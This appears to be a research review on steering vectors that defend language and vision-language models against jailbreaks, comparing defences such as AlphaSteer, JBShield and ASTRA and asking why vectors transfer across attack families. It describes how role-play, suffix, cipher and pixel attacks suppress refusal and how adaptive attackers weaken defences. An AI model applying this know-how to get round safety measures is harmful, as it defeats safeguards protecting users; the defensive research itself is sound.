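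The formula for Δa helps explain where transfer breaks down. As described, the refusal vector r comes from plain harmful and harmless requests, not from jailbreaks. Adding families to the training data should therefore change the weights w, which set the strength, but not the direction r. With all six families in the training data, pushes along r bring every score below 9. So r can stop all six kinds of attack, and AlphaSteer struggles with unseen families because it doesn't push hard enough. The probes of Kirch and colleagues have much the same problem, since in both cases a classifier learned from some families misjudges prompts from another.

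### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no jailbreak prompts for training. They start from the model's activations on plain harmful requests that it refuses, and search for directions that, when added at an earlier layer, cause large, consistent changes at a later one. Many of these directions make the model answer, which simulates a successful jailbreak. Of 512 directions, an average of 267 did this per request on Mistral 7B, 185 on Qwen2.5 7B and 148 on Llama 3 8B.

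The directions had mean cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.11, so hundreds of nearly perpendicular changes can each make a model comply. This doesn't show that real attack families are equally diverse, because the search penalises similar directions.

The defence itself is a small neural network that gives every activation a score, with higher scores for activations that lead to refusal. While the chat model runs, the defence moves each activation uphill in 20 small steps. Training alternates between two tasks:

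1. Search for simulated jailbreaks that the current defence finds hard to correct.
2. Update the network so that it pushes these towards refusal, while keeping the slope close to zero around harmless activations.

The average StrongREJECT score over the six families falls from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral, from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen and from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama 3. AlphaSteer scores 5.9, 4.5 and 5.4 on the same models, but it needed examples from all six families to reach its score on Mistral. When an attacker optimised suffixes against the defended Mistral model, the score for suffix attacks rose from 7.1 to between 12.6 and 15.5, still far below the undefended model's 63.3.

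The pressure to leave harmless prompts alone only partly works. On Mistral, the refusal rate for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rises from 1.7% to 20.7%, compared with 25.6% for AlphaSteer. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the network's ability to push different activations in different directions, but their comparison suggests this matters less than the training data. On Mistral, a one-step linear rule like AlphaSteer's scores between 2 and 8 on five families, and the full network scores between 1 and 7. Chen and colleagues also warn that encodings such as ciphers may produce activations that their simulation can't reach, and none of the six test families uses such an encoding.

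### JBShield's separate directions

The defence in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toxic direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, and a jailbreak direction for each attack family.

JBShield computes a jailbreak direction by pairing 30 jailbreak prompts at random with 30 plain harmful ones, subtracting their activations at the last token, and taking the direction that accounts for most of the squared length of these differences. If the differences have a large common part, this direction is close to their mean and therefore similar to a jailbreak vector. For each attack family, JBShield also chooses the layer where the jailbreak prompts are least similar to the plain harmful ones. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that this choice implicitly assumes the defender knows which family an attack belongs to.

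Zhang and colleagues interpreted the directions by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that align best with them. On Mistral 7B, the direction for PAIR aligned with "yes" and "sure", the one for AutoDAN with "character" and "persona", and the one for an encoding attack with "decode". The directions therefore at least partly represent the attacker's technique rather than its effect on refusal. The differences between jailbreak and harmless prompts often aligned with words such as "caution" and "warning". Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the models still recognise the harm.

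JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak if it activates both the toxic direction and the jailbreak direction. It then adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. Across nine attacks and five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Subtraction alone reduced it to 12%, and addition alone to 13%. Derya and Sunar later found that when attackers know how the defence works and adapt to it, it is much less robust than the original tests suggested.

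The original paper includes one cross-family test, which covers detection on Mistral 7B but not the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detector on one family and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed above 84% in most cases, and was above 90% for AutoDAN and two kinds of encoding or translation, whichever family the detector was calibrated on. Although the tests also include harmless prompts, accuracy appears to mean the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches, because detectors that flag nothing score zero in the same paper.

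The detector did poorly on Puzzler, an attack that hints at a harmful request without stating it. It caught about three quarters of these prompts, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was below 0.2. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten alarms were false.

The good results are also less informative than they look. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless ones, and on Mistral the detector still classified 81% of them as jailbreaks, so it seems to detect long, elaborate prompts and not just attacks. It made this mistake in fewer than 10% of cases on Vicuna 7B and the two Llama models, so a cross-family test on those models would have been more convincing.

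### Why the vectors transfer better

Part of the explanation may be that a defence like AlphaSteer has to distinguish prompts it should steer from those it should leave alone, while Ball and colleagues subtracted their vectors from every prompt. Sheng and colleagues compared selective and unconditional steering using the same models, attacks and refusal vector. Unconditional steering blocked at least as many attacks on average but severely damaged ordinary use. They did not repeat the comparison with AlphaSteer trained on one attack family and tested on another, so it is still a conjecture that selective steering accounts for the poor transfer on Mistral.

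To test it, one could add the refusal vector to every prompt in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If this brought all the unseen families below 9, the failure would clearly be in detection. One could also attach a detector trained on the source family to each of Ball and colleagues' vectors and measure how much transfer remained.

Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is also a different task from undoing its effect. Kirch and colleagues use probes to distinguish jailbreaks that succeed from those that fail, and a jailbreak vector doesn't have to contain the information needed to do this.

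A further toy example shows how prediction can fail when steering would work. Suppose the model refuses when the first of two numbers is above 2. On role-play prompts, successful attacks give (1, 2) and failed ones give (3, 2). A linear probe learns to predict success when the sum is below 4. Distraction prompts add 5 to the second number, so successful attacks give (1, 7) and failed ones give (3, 7). The probe predicts failure for both and is right half the time. Yet adding 2 to the first number would stop the successful attacks in both families.

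Nobody has shown that this happened to the probes, but it would be easy to check by measuring how well they rank prompts within a held-out family, instead of how often the prompts fall on the right side of a fixed threshold. The probe in the example still gives successful prompts a lower sum than failed ones, so measuring its ranking would recover accuracy lost to such a shift, but not accuracy lost because success depends on different features.

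JBShield, which tells jailbreaks from harmless prompts, transferred better than the probes, which tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. This fits the explanation above. But JBShield's cross-family test used a Mistral model, and a Mistral model was also the exception in the probe tests, so the difference may be due as much to the model as to the task.

The attacks also differ in that Ball and colleagues mostly used fixed templates, whereas PAIR and TAP write a new prompt each time. Prompts written this way could have less in common for a vector or detector to learn. In Chen and colleagues' test, training on suffixes transferred least to PAIR and TAP, but the gap was modest. It achieved 42 to 44% of the possible improvement on these two, compared with 51 to 53% on GPTFuzz and AutoDAN. The probes also performed poorly on fixed templates, so the use of new prompts can't be the main reason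 for the poor results.

It is unclear whether jailbreak vectors would work against rewritten requests. Ball and colleagues' collection contains no attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Sheng and colleagues' unconditional refusal vector blocked every PAIR attack on all three models, but it is not a jailbreak vector and it had severe side effects. Chua and colleagues' rewriting attack left the refusal signal high, so a vector that mainly restores refusal might well be less effective against attacks of that kind.

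## Transfer tests in models that read images

A vision-language model turns a picture into visual tokens and feeds them to a language model along with the prompt's text. Text and image share one residual stream, so researchers can build and subtract vectors much as they do in text-only models. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) divides image jailbreaks into two kinds. In a structure-based attack, the picture carries the harmful content, as printed words or as a scene from an image generator. In a perturbation-based attack, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an ordinary photo until the model tends to comply with harmful requests. Attackers often limit the adjustment, for instance to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, so that the photo looks much the same.

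### Removing the picture's effect on refusal

Even a blank picture can weaken refusal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, from March 2026, reports that adding one to openly harmful requests raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B by 28 percentage points. The researchers then looked for the part of a picture's effect that matters for jailbreaks. From a dataset called HADES, they took 50 harmful prompts with pictures that the model answered and 50 that it refused, and computed a jailbreak direction at each layer:

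d = mean(answered) − mean(refused), scaled to length 1

For a new prompt, they run the model with and without the picture and measure how far the picture moves the last token's activation along d:

s = (a_picture − a_text) · d

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole change, the defence, called JRS-Rem, subtracts s times d from the activation before the model starts its answer.

As a toy example, let d be (1, 0), and suppose the activation is (1, 2) without the picture and (4, 6) with it. The change is (3, 4), which has length 5, and s is 3. The ratio is 0.6, so the defence subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (1, 6). This restores the first number to its value without the picture and doesn't alter the second. JRS-Rem therefore removes the picture's effect along d but doesn't push the model any further towards refusal. It also can't stop a text-only jailbreak, because it only removes changes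 that a picture causes.

On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the defence cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES and from 81.4% to 11.7% on another dataset, MM-SafetyBench. Removing an equal amount along a random direction left the rates at 84.2% and 81.7%. Damage to the output therefore can't explain the improvement, unlike in the text-only experiment, where a random vector also stopped many attacks.

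### New datasets and new topics

The researchers repeated the test with directions from MM-SafetyBench and a third dataset, RedTeam2K. The table gives attack success rates (%) on LLaVA-1.5 7B for pictures that combine a scene with printed keywords.

| Tested on | No defence | HADES direction | MM-SafetyBench direction | RedTeam2K direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
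| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8 | 21.9 | 20.5 | 20.2 |

Each dataset's own direction works best on it, but the advantage is never more than 1.7 points.

They also built a direction from each of the five harm topics in HADES and tested it on the other four. The average attack success rates were within 1.8 points of those for the general HADES direction, though individual results differed by up to 3.5 points. Requests about financial harm were the hardest to stop, with 20 to 25% still succeeding whichever direction the researchers used.

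This is limited evidence of transfer between attack families, because the tests change the dataset or harm topic but not the attack family. All three datasets pair an openly harmful request with a generated scene, printed keywords or both. The equivalent in text would be to build a role-play vector from one set of harmful questions and test it on the same role-play prompt with other questions. Ball and colleagues already do this when they test a vector on its own attack type, since their training and test requests differ.

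The choice of samples is another problem. Ball and colleagues compare prompts with and without an attack, while JRS-Rem compares answered prompts with refused ones. Because both the answered and refused groups contain pictures, any effect the pictures have on every prompt cancels out, leaving whatever distinguishes answering from refusing. The result may be a refusal direction with its sign reversed. If so, the agreement between datasets shows that the model refuses different requests in a similar way, which is a much weaker finding than that different attacks work in a similar way.

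The cosine similarities fit this reading. The researchers computed nine directions, one for each dataset and picture type, and every pair had a cosine above 0.7 at layer 19. Directions from different datasets don't share a baseline of plain requests, so the geometric artefact that affects jailbreak vectors doesn't apply here, though all nine directions do run from refusal to compliance.

The measurements of s are more informative because they concern the effect of the pictures rather than how the researchers chose the direction. In successful jailbreaks, s is usually more than 0.3 times the length of the whole change, compared with less than 0.1 for harmless prompts. A ratio of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the squared length, so most of a picture's effect can lie in other directions even when the jailbreak succeeds.

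The HADES direction also faced some different attacks:

- **Harm only in the picture.** The text of the request sounds harmless. The success rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3% on LLaVA, from 66.8% to 9.2% on ShareGPT4V and from 67.7% to 3.6% on InternVL.
- **Shuffled text and image.** The rate fell from 85.2% to 14.9% on LLaVA, with similar drops on the other two models.
- **Optimised pixels.** The rate fell from 76.1% to 11.3% on LLaVA. However, the test pictures also included the original HADES scenes and keywords, so undoing the effect of those might have been enough.

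The shuffling tests and the tests with harmful content only in the image come closest to measuring transfer between attack families, although they reuse the HADES requests. The weak result on LLaVA suggests that transfer is less complete when the attack technique changes than when only the dataset changes.

The transfer tests across datasets and topics used only LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. HADES attacks on the newer Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded 2.4% of the time without a defence, which leaves little room to measure transfer.

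### From altered pixels to other attacks

Wang and colleagues built their vectors from 16 photos with optimised pixels. They repeatedly masked random sets of visual tokens and estimated which 15 tokens did most to make the model open its answer with "Sure". Their vector is

v = mean(a_photo − a_masked)

where a_masked comes from the same photo without those 15 tokens. The user's text is empty in both cases, so there is no harmful request to answer or refuse. This vector is closer to a jailbreak vector than the JRS-Rem direction is, because it compares the presence and absence of the attack. Selecting tokens that encourage "Sure" could still make it partly a direction for compliance.

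The ASTRA defence subtracts the vector while the model generates its answer. The more closely an activation aligns with the vector, relative to an average for ordinary images, the more ASTRA subtracts. If the alignment is negative, it subtracts nothing.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) starts from the same kind of photos. Its defence, NullSteer, pushes attacked activations towards refusal with a matrix like AlphaSteer's, and also uses the differences that masking causes. The published formula adds these differences to the activations, which should strengthen the jailbreak, so it probably contains a sign error. Even with the sign corrected, NullSteer does more than subtract a vector, and its explicit refusal target makes it harder to attribute transfer to something the attacks share.

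Both teams took vectors from pixel attacks with a limit of 16 steps and tested them on other attacks. The table gives average success rates in percent. The pixel rows cover three attack algorithms at two limits, and the structure-based rows cover scenes, printed text and both together.

| Model | Attack tested | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | Pixel changes | 76 | 11 | 9 |
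| MiniGPT-4 13B | Structure-based | 34 | 8 | 7 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | Optimised text suffix | 58 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixel changes | 78 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Structure-based | 40 | 28 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Optimised text suffix | 82 | 31 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Pixel changes | 82 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Structure-based | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Optimised text suffix | 93 | 15 | 14 |

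Transfer is better to text suffixes than to structure-based images on every model. ASTRA reduces suffix success by 62 to 84% of its original value, but structure-based success by only 29 to 76%. This may be because pixel attacks and suffixes both come from an optimisation that pushes the model to begin by agreeing, and this shared method matters more than whether the attack is text or an image. The structure-based test is therefore the clearer case of transfer between families.

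On a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the share of harmless questions that the models answered with ASTRA stayed the same or rose slightly for all three models, so ASTRA's results don't come from making them refuse everything.

ASTRA's random control is less useful. On Qwen2-VL, a random vector left the success rate of pixel attacks almost unchanged, at 65 to 76%, while ASTRA reduced it to between 5 and 18%. But the size of ASTRA's push depends on how well the activation aligns with the vector, and a random vector hardly aligns with any activation. The control therefore probably steered the model very little, so it can't be used to measure how much a random push as large as ASTRA's would damage the output.

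NullSteer's small lead over ASTRA is weak evidence that it is the better defence. The undefended and ASTRA figures in Zhu and colleagues' cross-attack test match those in Wang and colleagues' earlier paper to the last digit, so they were probably copied from it. Wang and colleagues used 80 items for each type of structure-based image, so a single run can only give multiples of 1.25%. None of NullSteer's nine figures for these attacks is such a multiple. They may be averages over several runs or come from different test items. Zhu and colleagues' text also contradicts their table on which defence stopped more suffix attacks on MiniGPT-4.

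ASTRA's results were more mixed in a separate test. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on 40 harmful requests in eight forms, including printed text, altered pixels and shuffled content. ASTRA lowered the average attack success rate from 63% to 10% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 24% to 9% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. On Qwen2.5-VL, it stopped all 40 successes of an attack that optimises the image and text together, but the shuffling attack's successes rose from 7 to 13.

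On a 7B version of MiniGPT-4, ASTRA lowered the average attack success rate only slightly, from 26% to 23%. Printed-text attacks succeeded on 20 requests, down from 21. The vector may not have worked on that model at all, so this result doesn't necessarily show a failure to transfer. One of the pixel attacks succeeded only twice without the defence and three times with it, which is too few to tell whether the vector had any effect.

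Wang and colleagues also let attackers optimise new photos with full knowledge of the defence. The new photos jailbroke Qwen2-VL 58 to 69% of the time, nearly as often as attacks on the undefended model, but jailbroke MiniGPT-4 only 14 to 25% of the time. The photos that succeed on Qwen2-VL may rely less on the direction that ASTRA subtracts.

### Text vectors against altered pixels

Wang and colleagues also tested transfer from text to images. As a baseline, they used Ball and colleagues' method to build a vector from text jailbreak templates, then applied it against pixel attacks. Another baseline was a refusal vector in the style of Panickssery and colleagues. The success rates in the table are averages over four limits on the pixel changes. The ordinary-photo column shows how often the model answers harmful requests without a pixel attack.

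| Model | Ordinary photo | Pixel attack, no defence | Text jailbreak vector | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 24.6 | 48.6 | 38.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 13.6 | 54.3 | 22.5 | 22.0 |

The text jailbreak vector removed 78% of the success that the pixel attack added on LLaVA, 43% on MiniGPT-4 and 3% on Qwen2-VL. In a separate toxicity test, the vector made Qwen2-VL's answers more toxic. Wang and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that text and image jailbreaks use different mechanisms.

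The LLaVA result doesn't fit that conclusion well, and neither does the refusal vector's result on Qwen2-VL. The refusal vector also comes from text, yet it more than halves the success of pixel attacks. A mismatch between text and images therefore can't fully explain why the jailbreak vector fails on that model. An unsuitable layer or strength could be part of the reason. Testing the same jailbreak vector against text jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL would show whether it works there at all.

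Wang and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation for ASTRA's success on unseen attacks, suggesting that one harmful direction persists however an attacker triggers the behaviour. Both explanations could be partly right if attacks produce different activations while the model processes the prompt but similar ones once it generates a harmful answer. ASTRA steers only while the model generates its answer, so its transfer may depend on that later similarity.

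Zhu and colleagues also list the text jailbreak vector as a baseline, but their figures are identical, so there is only one set of measurements.

### Agreement with the text-only results

Only the tests from pixel changes to structure-based pictures and from text templates to pixel changes truly cross attack families. Both show some transfer, but much less than Ball and colleagues found between text attacks, where only 2.7% of attacks still succeeded. After ASTRA, structure-based attacks still succeed at 24% of their original rate on MiniGPT-4, 42% on LLaVA and 71% on Qwen2-VL. These results are closer to those of AlphaSteer, which achieved about half the possible improvement on unseen text families.

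The difference might come from the method rather than the images, since ASTRA adjusts its strength and leaves the prompt alone, unlike the fixed subtraction of Ball and colleagues. None of these studies runs the test needed to separate the two explanations, which is to repeat the text experiment in a vision-language model, with a vector for each image and text family and the same fixed subtraction throughout.

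## What partial transfer shows about a common mechanism

Ball and colleagues argue from transfer to a common mechanism in three steps:

1. Vectors from different families point in similar directions.
2. Subtracting one family's vector usually stops another family's attacks.
3. Therefore the families make the model comply through a shared mechanism.

The paper's abstract says that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism", while its introduction concludes that they do. The paper infers a shared mechanism from similar vectors, but its hypothesis is the converse, that jailbreaks which work through a similar mechanism should have similar vectors. Even if that is true, similar vectors can have other causes, such as the baseline of plain requests that all the vectors share.

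Transfer also doesn't prove a common mechanism, because subtracting a vector shows what is enough to restore refusal, which may differ from what the attack changed. Suppose a model computes a refusal score by subtracting the pressure to follow instructions from the harm it recognises, and refuses when the score is above 0.5. For a plain harmful request, recognised harm is 1.0 and pressure is 0. One attack lowers recognised harm to 0.3, while another leaves it at 1.0 and raises the pressure to 0.7. Both attacks reduce the score to 0.3, so the model answers.

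Subtracting the first attack's vector during the second attack raises recognised harm to 1.7, which returns the score to 1.0, and the model refuses. The reverse works equally well. Transfer is therefore perfect even though the two vectors are perpendicular and act on different quantities. The only thing they have in common is that the model combines both quantities into one score.

Whether that counts as a common mechanism depends partly on what one wants to know. A defender may need only a shared score to restore refusal, but one can learn little from it about why safety training failed or which warning signs a detector should look for.

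### One shared coordinate is enough

A second model, which is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies, reproduces the main findings with very little in common between the attacks. A plain harmful request has a refusal coordinate of 1.0, and the model refuses whenever this coordinate is above 0.5. Two attacks each shift the activations by a vector of length 1. Both vectors have −0.7 on the refusal coordinate, and the rest of each lies in a private direction, perpendicular to the other's:

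- v₁ = (−0.7, 0.71, 0)
- v₂ = (−0.7, 0, 0.71)

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, equal to the lowest of the four means that Ball and colleagues report. Either attack lowers the refusal coordinate from 1.0 to 0.3, and the model complies. Subtracting v₁ under the second attack raises the coordinate to 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, which fully restores refusal. The activation still differs from the original, because the private coordinates end up at −0.71 and 0.71 instead of zero.

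A third attack moves the activations five times as far, mostly in directions unrelated to refusal. It lowers the refusal coordinate by 0.75, to 0.25, so it works as a jailbreak. Scaling its vector to length 1 changes the refusal component from −0.75 to −0.15. Subtracting the scaled vector under the second attack raises the coordinate only from 0.3 to 0.45, and the model still complies. Subtracting v₂ under the third attack raises it from 0.25 to 0.95, and the model refuses.

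One shared coordinate is therefore enough to explain moderate similarity, strong transfer and asymmetry. Failed transfer is just as ambiguous, because one of the vectors fails even though all three attacks lower the same coordinate. Learned defences' poor results on held-out families don't settle the question either, because a detector can miss an attack that steering would have stopped.

The model underestimates how similar weak vectors are to the others. Its weak third vector has a cosine of only 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.1, with the other two, but the real encyclopedia vectors, which are also weak, were only slightly less similar to the rest. Real jailbreak vectors probably share something besides the part that controls refusal, such as the common baseline or a trace of the added text.

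### Four explanations of transfer

At least four explanations fit broad transfer, and more than one of them may be true.

Most of the evidence is against the idea that all families cause the same early change, such as weakening the model's recognition of harm while it reads the request. If they did, vectors built and subtracted in early layers should already transfer, and every family should alter the same signals. But on Qwen, vectors from layer 4 were barely better than a random one, and the three attacks that Chua and colleagues measured changed the harmfulness and refusal signals in three different ways. However, layer 4 is only a tenth of the way through the network, so a common change could still arise before layer 15, the next layer that Ball and colleagues tried, where subtraction worked well.

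Another possibility is that attack families work in different ways but all affect the same late refusal step. If so, vectors from early layers should transfer badly and those from later layers well, and transfer should depend mainly on each vector's refusal component. Studies of single families do point to different causes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of optimised suffixes to attention. The chat template tokens before the answer take in information mainly from the suffix, which suppresses the representation of the instruction at those tokens.

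Role-play seems to leave the request more intact. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, and put both into the same role-play prompts. They measured how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless survives:

retained share = (d_wrapped · d_plain) / |d_plain|²

Here d_plain is the mean activation for the harmful requests minus that for their harmless partners, and d_wrapped is the same difference inside the role-play prompt. A share near one means role-play leaves the difference about as strong along its original direction. The difference stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the answer. Where the researchers could compare outcomes, it was weaker for requests where role-play had overturned the refusal than for those the model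 still refused. This is better evidence than a drop measured only on successful attacks, because it links the size of the drop to the outcome within one kind of attack.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) gives more direct evidence that different attacks converge at a late stage. Coalson and Hong measured the cosine similarity between one refusal direction and activations under six attacks, including optimised suffixes, AutoDAN and PAIR. All six attacks lowered the similarity in most cases, by up to 83%. Removing the direction by itself sharply increased attack success on all four models they tried. They conclude that these attacks all succeed partly by suppressing this direction.

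This is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR leaves the refusal signal high. One reason may be that Coalson and Hong's direction runs from harmless requests to refused harmful ones, so an attack could lower the signal they measured by hiding the harm, without affecting refusal itself. They also averaged over layers, whereas Chua and colleagues' result for PAIR comes from the late layers.

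If attacks converge on a single step, a model with several independent ways to refuse should resist many families at once. Coalson and Hong trained models to have these by finding a direction whose removal disabled refusal, removing it, training the model to refuse without it, and then repeating the process with all the earlier directions removed. The average success rate across the six attacks fell to 1.6%. This is consistent with attacks converging at a late step, but the training also included 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which could have lowered the success rate on their own.

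The vectors might instead share a trace of the extra prompt text. Subtracting it would make a wrapped request look like a bare one, and the model refuses bare harmful requests. If so, a vector from harmless requests in the same wrappers should stop attacks nearly as well as a jailbreak vector, and so should a vector from a wrapper that doesn't work, such as the inverted refusal-suppression rules. Transfer should also be best between attacks that add similar text. The suffix vector counts against this explanation, because it comes from short strings of gibberish but still stopped every long role-play prompt.

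Finally, the subtraction might push any input towards refusal, whatever the attack had done to it. The steered model should then refuse harmless requests too, and a vector from an unrelated source should work just as well if it overlaps equally with refusal. This explanation is about the steering, so it can be true alongside a late meeting point, which is about the attacks. Both are true in the model with one shared coordinate. If harmless requests have a refusal coordinate of 0 there, subtracting v₁ raises it to 0.7, and the model refuses them too.

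### Vectors built for unrelated behaviours

Two audits from 2026 make the general push a serious possibility. Li and colleagues changed attack success with trait vectors that had nothing to do with jailbreaks, and on five of six models a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect well. (Judging by the reported p-values, that is a comparison of only about nine vectors per model.)

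The relationship was steeper in larger models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a cosine 0.1 higher went with a fall in attack success of about 13 points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 19 points on the 32-billion-parameter version. Differences in vector length could explain part of this gap. But if larger models really are more sensitive, non-specific effects could be an even bigger problem in them than in the smaller models that Ball and colleagues steered.

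Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from their vectors, and the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25% on the five larger models. With prefix injection on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. If the vectors worked only through the refusal component, removing it should have left them with almost no effect. Random variation alone would keep these averages above zero, because the researchers averaged the size of each change and ignored its sign, but it could not plausibly account for 17 points.

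These results suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the missing component. Either way, a single refusal direction seems to predict a vector's effect well but explain its mechanism poorly. Vectors that overlap with it may also overlap with other directions that affect refusal. The single coordinate in the toy model shouldn't be equated with any one measured direction.

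*Steering Externalities* shows that the effect doesn't need a jailbreak prompt at all. Adding the compliance vector raised the share of plain harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. The vector for JSON output raised it from 0 to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B. The paper's account is close to the toy model: if the model refuses when a score w · a is high enough, then adding a vector v at strength α changes the score by

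α(w · v)

whatever the vector was meant to do. The researchers also compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token of an answer. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, where a model either begins a refusal or starts to comply.

Both audits make the argument from transfer much weaker, but they don't show that jailbreak vectors are no better than unrelated ones. The largest reduction from a trait vector was 50 points, while jailbreak vectors left about 3% of previously successful attacks working. These results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, prompts and steering strengths. A fair comparison would pair each jailbreak vector with a trait vector of the same length and the same cosine similarity to the refusal direction, and test both on the same attacks. If the jailbreak vector still did better, it would have to contain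 something that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

### Attacks outside the experiments

Even if all the attacks that Ball and colleagues steered share a mechanism, other jailbreaks may not use it. They left out base64 and rot13 encodings, attacks that need a system prompt, and attacks spread over several turns. They included two lighter ways of disguising a request, swapping letters for symbols and dropping the vowels, but built no vectors from them because neither succeeded on more than 20% of requests for any of the four susceptible models. They acknowledge that other types of attack may work through distinctly different processes.

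Encodings matter more now than they did for those models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published in May, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and the other nine use role-play, prompt injection, suffixes and similar techniques. Most of the 28 come from attacks on deployed safeguards by experienced red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a range of techniques, so the proportion that use ciphers doesn't show how common ciphers are in everyday misuse. It does suggest that a study without ciphers misses a large part of what skilled attackers try.

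A cipher attack only works if the model can decode the cipher, and in the same study Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The small models of 2023 and 2024 may have been unable to follow many of these attacks, so testing these attacks would require more capable open models.

Ciphers could also behave differently under steering. A jailbreak vector comes from the last token of the instruction, and the model may not have decoded an encrypted request by then. Its harmfulness signal would then be low because it hasn't decoded the request yet, rather than because the attack suppressed the signal. Subtracting a role-play vector might still make the model refuse, but it might also make it refuse harmless text in the same cipher. A test of transfer to ciphers would have to include such text.

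Some attacks target the separate classifiers that screen a conversation rather than the chat model's refusal. Zhu and colleagues also tested one of these, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a prefix that gets past the classifiers. They suggest that the chat model can ignore the prefix and answer the question. If so, the attack works by changing the classifier's activations, and a vector built from the chat model's activations would not capture that change.

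### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four experiments would give different results depending on the explanation. The table shows the simplest prediction in each case.

| Experiment | Same early change | Late meeting point | Trace of extra text | General push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusal directions from the vector | Much transfer remains | Little remains | Much remains | Little remains |
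| Subtract a vector from harmless requests in the same wrapper | Little effect | Little effect | Attacks stop | Depends on its overlap with refusal |
| Find the smallest dose that works | Similar for all source families | Depends on the vector's refusal component | Lower when source and target add similar text | Close to the dose at which harmless requests fail |
| Limit subtraction to some layers and tokens | Works early, at the request | Works later, just before the answer | Works where the model represents the added text | Works in many places, even during the answer alone |

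Removing refusal directions sounds like the harmfulness-removal test that Ball and colleagues ran, but their direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. The results of Li and colleagues also suggest that taking out a single direction would leave much of the effect in place, which could look like evidence for a shared early change. It would be safer to remove several at once. Coalson and Hong do this to activations during training, and the same formula would work for a jailbreak vector v:

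v_reduced = v − QQᵀv

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the known refusal directions. Transfer that survives removing these directions could still depend on a refusal direction nobody has found yet.

The experiment with harmless wrappers has a partial precedent in the role-play study. To find layers where steering restores refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added a repair vector, which equals the harmless-wrapper vector minus the jailbreak vector. Adding it subtracts the jailbreak vector after removing whatever the wrapper also does to harmless requests, which is close to what a test of the extra-text explanation needs. But they treat this search as exploratory, because they used the same requests to build the vector and to measure its effect. Their wrappers are also all role-play, so a repair vector built from role-play still needs to be tested against suffixes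 or distraction.

They also split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part with little effect by itself could matter a lot when other parts were present. The parts could still work through the same mechanism. In the toy model, if two parts each lower the refusal coordinate by 0.3, either one alone leaves it at 0.7, and the model refuses. Both together leave it at 0.4, and the model complies.

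Finding the lowest strength that stops an attack would require repeating the subtraction at many strengths, on both attacked and harmless requests. In the toy model, v₁ stops the second attack at any strength above 0.29, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is just over 0.5. The model refuses a harmless request at coordinate 0 only at strengths above 0.71. Testing for over-refusal at one strength could therefore be misleading. At full strength the model refuses both requests, so v₁ would seem to cause refusal indiscriminately, but at half strength the model refuses only the attack. If an attack lowers the coordinate to −0.1, however, stopping it takes a strength of 0.86, at which the model also refuses harmless requests.

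Comparing doses would also show whether the parts of a vector specific to its attack family matter. If a family's own vector works at a much lower dose than another family's vector with the same refusal component, something specific to the family contributes to the vector's success.

Limiting the subtraction to particular layers and tokens would help locate the common part. Chowdhury and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and only at the tokens that introduce the answer. In some runs they replaced the activations there with those recorded for the same request without one part of the wrapper. Replacement is stricter than subtraction because it restores a state that the model produces and can't overshoot it. Reversing selected changes restored refusal on requests that weren't used to build the vectors.

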